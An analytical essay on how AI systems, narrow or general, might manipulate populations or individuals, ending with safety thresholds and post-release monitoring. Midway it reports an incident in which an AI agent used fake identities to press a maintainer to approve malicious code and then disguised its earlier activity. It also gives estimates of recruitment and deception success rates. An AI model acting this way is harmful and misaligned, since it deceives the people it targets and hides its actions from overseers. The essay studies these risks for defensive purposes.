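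The system Chollet describes is an uplift model with opinions as the outcome. He refers to people with a similar "psychological profile", but any features that predict their responses would work. The model also needs a record of how their views changed, which is harder to get because clicks do not provide it. Kokotajlo points out that language models make things like ideology easy to measure. In Nautilus' *Is Facebook Really Scarier Than Google*, Chollet also cites Facebook's experiments on users' moods and opinions. The published experiment on mood found only tiny effects, so it is evidence that a feed can influence people, but not that it can control them.

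*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that analyses of AI risk often lack concrete, step-by-step accounts of how systems could go from their present abilities to causing a catastrophe. Such an account could include several tasks called "manipulation", which make very different demands on a system.

### Tasks that volume can do

Shifting a population's average behaviour requires the least understanding. A platform can do it by trial and error, as the headline algorithm does, provided someone writes the messages and decides which behaviour to change.

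Keeping users engaged is even better suited to trial and error, because every visit provides a new result. Barnes reports that Replika, a company that sells AI companions, used guilt-tripping and deceived users about the companion's ability to learn and grow. Guilt-tripping could come from a designer with some insight into loneliness, or from a system that tries many ways of saying goodbye and counts how many users return after each.

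Engagement can also make up for persuasion that fades. Barnes notes that a persuader need not change someone's mind permanently if she keeps returning before the effect wears off. Suppose that each monthly conversation moves a person's opinion by 10 points, and half of the total shift fades before the next conversation. The total will be 10 points after the first conversation, 15 after the second and 17.5 after the third, and will approach 20. This assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which is doubtful, but it shows how a system that can plan only one conversation ahead might have a lasting influence.

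Recruiting a few willing people out of millions depends mainly on finding them, although it looks more like a human skill. Suppose one person in 100,000 would run an illegal errand for a stranger online. A system that contacts ten million people will reach about 100 such people, even if it cannot persuade the rest.

Learning to recruit more efficiently is slow because successes are rare. To distinguish a message that recruits one person in 100,000 from one that recruits two, a system would have to send each to about 2.4 million people. It could learn faster by counting replies, but many people who reply will have no intention of helping. Mass contact also makes detection more likely, since a single recipient who reports the message can alert the platform and the police.

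After the first reply, a recruiter has to answer questions and calm doubts, which a fixed script does badly. Language models can do this if they don't refuse. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* introduces a test of whether models try to persuade people of harmful things, and reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced empathic and coercive arguments when told to persuade a user to join ISIS. The test doesn't measure how many people such arguments would recruit.

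### Winning over one particular person

A manipulator who must influence one particular official or engineer has few chances to learn from failure. The target may have given years of interviews, but these reveal her opinions and style, not how she reacts to attempts at manipulation.

One of Kokotajlo's examples shows that the obstacle is the difficulty of repeating experiments on a target, not the number of targets. He thinks that tricks for reliably making a target agree to a request are more likely to work on AI systems than on people, because someone could steal a copy of an AI and run huge numbers of experiments on it. Nobody can copy an official, and although a manipulator could practise on a simulation of her, the search would then run into the problem that Dezfouli and colleagues describe, finding errors in the model instead of weaknesses in the person.

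Understanding the target is the obvious substitute for general intelligence. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum post, argues that a persuasive AI would target the leaders of AI companies first, and that they would be easier to win over than most people. In its account, they reached their positions partly by expecting AI to turn out well, and they are biased in favour of what they helped create. Persuading them this way would use theory of mind in the ordinary sense, since the AI would work out what to tell them from what they hope and believe. The post argues from the leaders' motives and gives no evidence that an AI could exploit those motives.

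In August 2026, an *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, described a real attempt to manipulate one person. AISI had given AI agents a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access and with the developers' misuse filters switched off. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

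Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It had a hard task, and deception was one of the methods it tried. In some runs, AISI had accidentally made the task look impossible to complete legitimately. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, most of them by this one agent, and no evidence of resulting harm. AISI declined Scientific American's interview requests, so the public account depends heavily on AISI's own investigation. However, AISI said that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, would independently review the case.

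AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. That uncertainty matters for judging its intent but not its methods. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* reports that some researchers define AI deception as any output that is false or gives people false beliefs. Under this definition, the agent was trying to deceive the maintainer, whatever it took the maintainer to be.

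The agent had to investigate its target, invent people who might influence him or her, and respond to objections it could not have rehearsed. A headline algorithm could not have attempted this. The case illustrates what manipulating a single person requires, but because the agent failed, it is no evidence that current agents are good at it. A handful of events under unusual conditions also cannot show how often agents would try. AISI adds that in several cases the difference between failure and success was small and depended on human vigilance.

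Making many attempts becomes useful again if the manipulator needs to fool only one of many people. Suppose 300 projects each depend on a single reviewer, and a crude approach has an independent 1 per cent chance of fooling each reviewer. The chance that at least one will approve the code is 95 per cent. If every project requires two independent approvals, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. This supports the warnings of security specialists who, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*, criticised approval processes that rely on one person's judgement. These figures assume that reviewers do not warn one another, and in practice a few failed attempts might alert the others.

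### Keeping up a long deception

A single lie has to fit only what the listener already knows, but a deception lasting months also has to fit everything the deceiver has said before. Ten statements form 45 pairs that could contain a contradiction, and 200 statements form 19,900. If each pair has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing a contradiction, the deceiver has about a 96 per cent chance of making ten statements undetected, and almost no chance of making 200.

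This exaggerates the difficulty, because most statements are unrelated to each other and victims overlook a lot. Software can also keep a perfect record of what it has said. But a record is not enough if the deceiver must know which contradictions the victim will notice, what she has heard from others and what she has begun to suspect. This is hard to learn by trial and error, since a deception that collapses after six months provides only one result and little evidence of which statement caused the collapse.

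The MAX adversary in the trust game won people's trust and then betrayed it without general intelligence, but the game lasted only ten rounds and involved no conversation. A longer deception in which the deceiver has to answer questions requires planning over long periods and tracking another person's beliefs. Barnes thinks it plausible, though far from certain, that this kind of planning will arrive several years later than persuasion over minutes or hours.

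### Human goals and human resistance

People who see narrow systems as a danger can point out that such systems already influence millions of users. Sceptics reply that the systems only amplify goals that humans set. Neither a feed nor an algorithm that increases turnout has political goals of its own. The sceptics are right about the systems tested on whole populations so far, none of which decided for itself which election to influence or what to do after winning it.

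But the system doesn't need to devise a strategy if people supply one. Barnes mentions an estimate that Chinese party workers wrote about 500 million social media posts to improve opinion of the party, and she thinks language models could easily take over such work. A government that already knows what it wants people to believe gains a great deal from a tool that can only write and test messages repeatedly.

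Humans can also set a goal without intending its consequences. Barnes cites, with some caution, a leaked report on groups linked to Russia that ran many of Facebook's largest pages aimed at particular communities. Most of the people running the pages wanted money and had little interest in politics. They posted whatever got the most engagement, and over time this became misinformation and divisive content. They were doing by hand what the headline algorithm does automatically, and the political effects, whatever their size, were a by-product.

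Sceptics also say that people can resist influence. Mind Matters compares social media to supermarkets, which arrange lighting and shelves to make people buy more, and argues that customers are free to shop elsewhere. This is a fair point about any one customer, but the supermarket makes money if a few per cent more customers pick up a chocolate bar. People also learn to ignore familiar tricks. Kokotajlo answers that software can learn continuously from a whole population, whereas earlier propagandists had only slow and unreliable signs of what was working.

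Competition is a stronger check. Two campaigns with equally good tools may cancel out much of each other's effect, and counter-messages can undo a temporary shift. Kokotajlo doubts that the tools will be equal, because larger movements have more money and data. Counter-messages will be scarce in countries where the government controls the media and removes dissenting posts. Little is known about how far narrow systems could shift public opinion there, since the field experiments were done on American users of competing platforms.

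On this evidence, an AI system does not need general intelligence to manipulate a population dangerously if people choose the goal, the target and the timing. It would probably need general intelligence to take power by manipulation without human allies, because it would have to win over particular people and sustain deceptions while making its own plans.

### Keeping AI systems ignorant of people

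Building AI that knows little about humans might be one way to prevent manipulation. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, urge researchers to work more on this approach. A good psychological model would help an AI predict its overseers' mistakes and find loopholes they had missed. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore think a system that models people accurately is close in design to one that manipulates them.

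Their main argument is that inspectors' approval is better evidence of a good design when the designer has not learned how to win it. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI designs transport networks for a city, 10 per cent of its designs are good, and inspectors approve every good one. If the AI knows nothing about inspectors, perhaps 2 per cent of the bad designs also look good, so about 15 per cent of approved designs are bad. If the AI has learned what inspectors like, half of the bad designs may look good, so about 82 per cent of approved designs are bad.

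Kumar and Garrabrant define a human model broadly enough to include a system that only predicts whether people will answer yes or no. A response model seems to fall under this definition, although it may contain no psychology, so their safeguard in principle covers purely statistical systems.

The safeguard is easy to misapply in practice. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest, for example, that an AI trained in a computer-generated world is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Such training would remove much of the information about people that a language model learns. But the headline algorithm never had that information, and it gets what it needs from a few thousand clicks. Its operators could withhold data about people only by cutting off those clicks, and without them the algorithm would not work.

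Developers can also introduce feedback. If they reject each design that looks wrong and adjust the system until one passes, they favour systems whose mistakes they cannot see. This problem resembles the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge it but think the pressure is weaker than when the AI itself optimises for approval. They also admit that a system that knows nothing about people is hard to make useful to them. The proposal comes too late for language models trained on human writing, because they have already learned about people from it.

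### Thresholds for harmful manipulation

Developers can instead test how well a model manipulates people and add protections if it does too well. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm.

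A threshold of this kind concerns what a model can do to people, so in principle it applies equally to a model that understands minds and one that has learned only from people's responses. Google DeepMind's experiments measure both efficacy and propensity. Efficacy would be the more useful measure here, because a test of propensity looks for manipulative tactics and might find none in a system that selects among ordinary-looking messages.

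Tactics can also emerge without anyone intending them. VentureBeat's *The power of persuasion*, on work by Google DeepMind researchers, describes the decoy, a third option that makes another one more appealing. An online shop that tests hundreds of price lists may find that it sells more large subscriptions when it adds an overpriced medium-sized one. The shop would have arrived at a decoy by counting sales, and only someone who examined the price list would recognise it as one.

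A test before release can fail to flag a system that learns from responses, because the system may not have learned anything yet. A contextual bandit has almost no data to guide its choices on its first day, but six months later it may be much more effective, even though nobody has changed its code. A language model can also pass the test and then become more persuasive when a customer trains a second system to pick its replies, as happened with the small Llama model in the *Science* trial.

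Safety evaluations can also miss small average effects. Facebook's effect on turnout in 2010 was 0.39 percentage points. If about half of people normally vote, an experiment would need more than 250,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of that size. Few safety evaluations could be that large. Developers also write these thresholds for their most capable general models, so a feed or an advertising system may never be covered.

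Monitoring after release would suit such systems better. A platform with 50 million users could keep a random 1 per cent on a version that does not learn from responses. Comparing the two groups would usually detect a difference as small as 0.2 percentage points in a yes-or-no outcome. The platform would have to measure what people believe or do elsewhere, since clicks would show only that the system was good at getting clicks. The comparison would also miss effects that spread from one group to the other, and outsiders would have to trust the company to publish the result.
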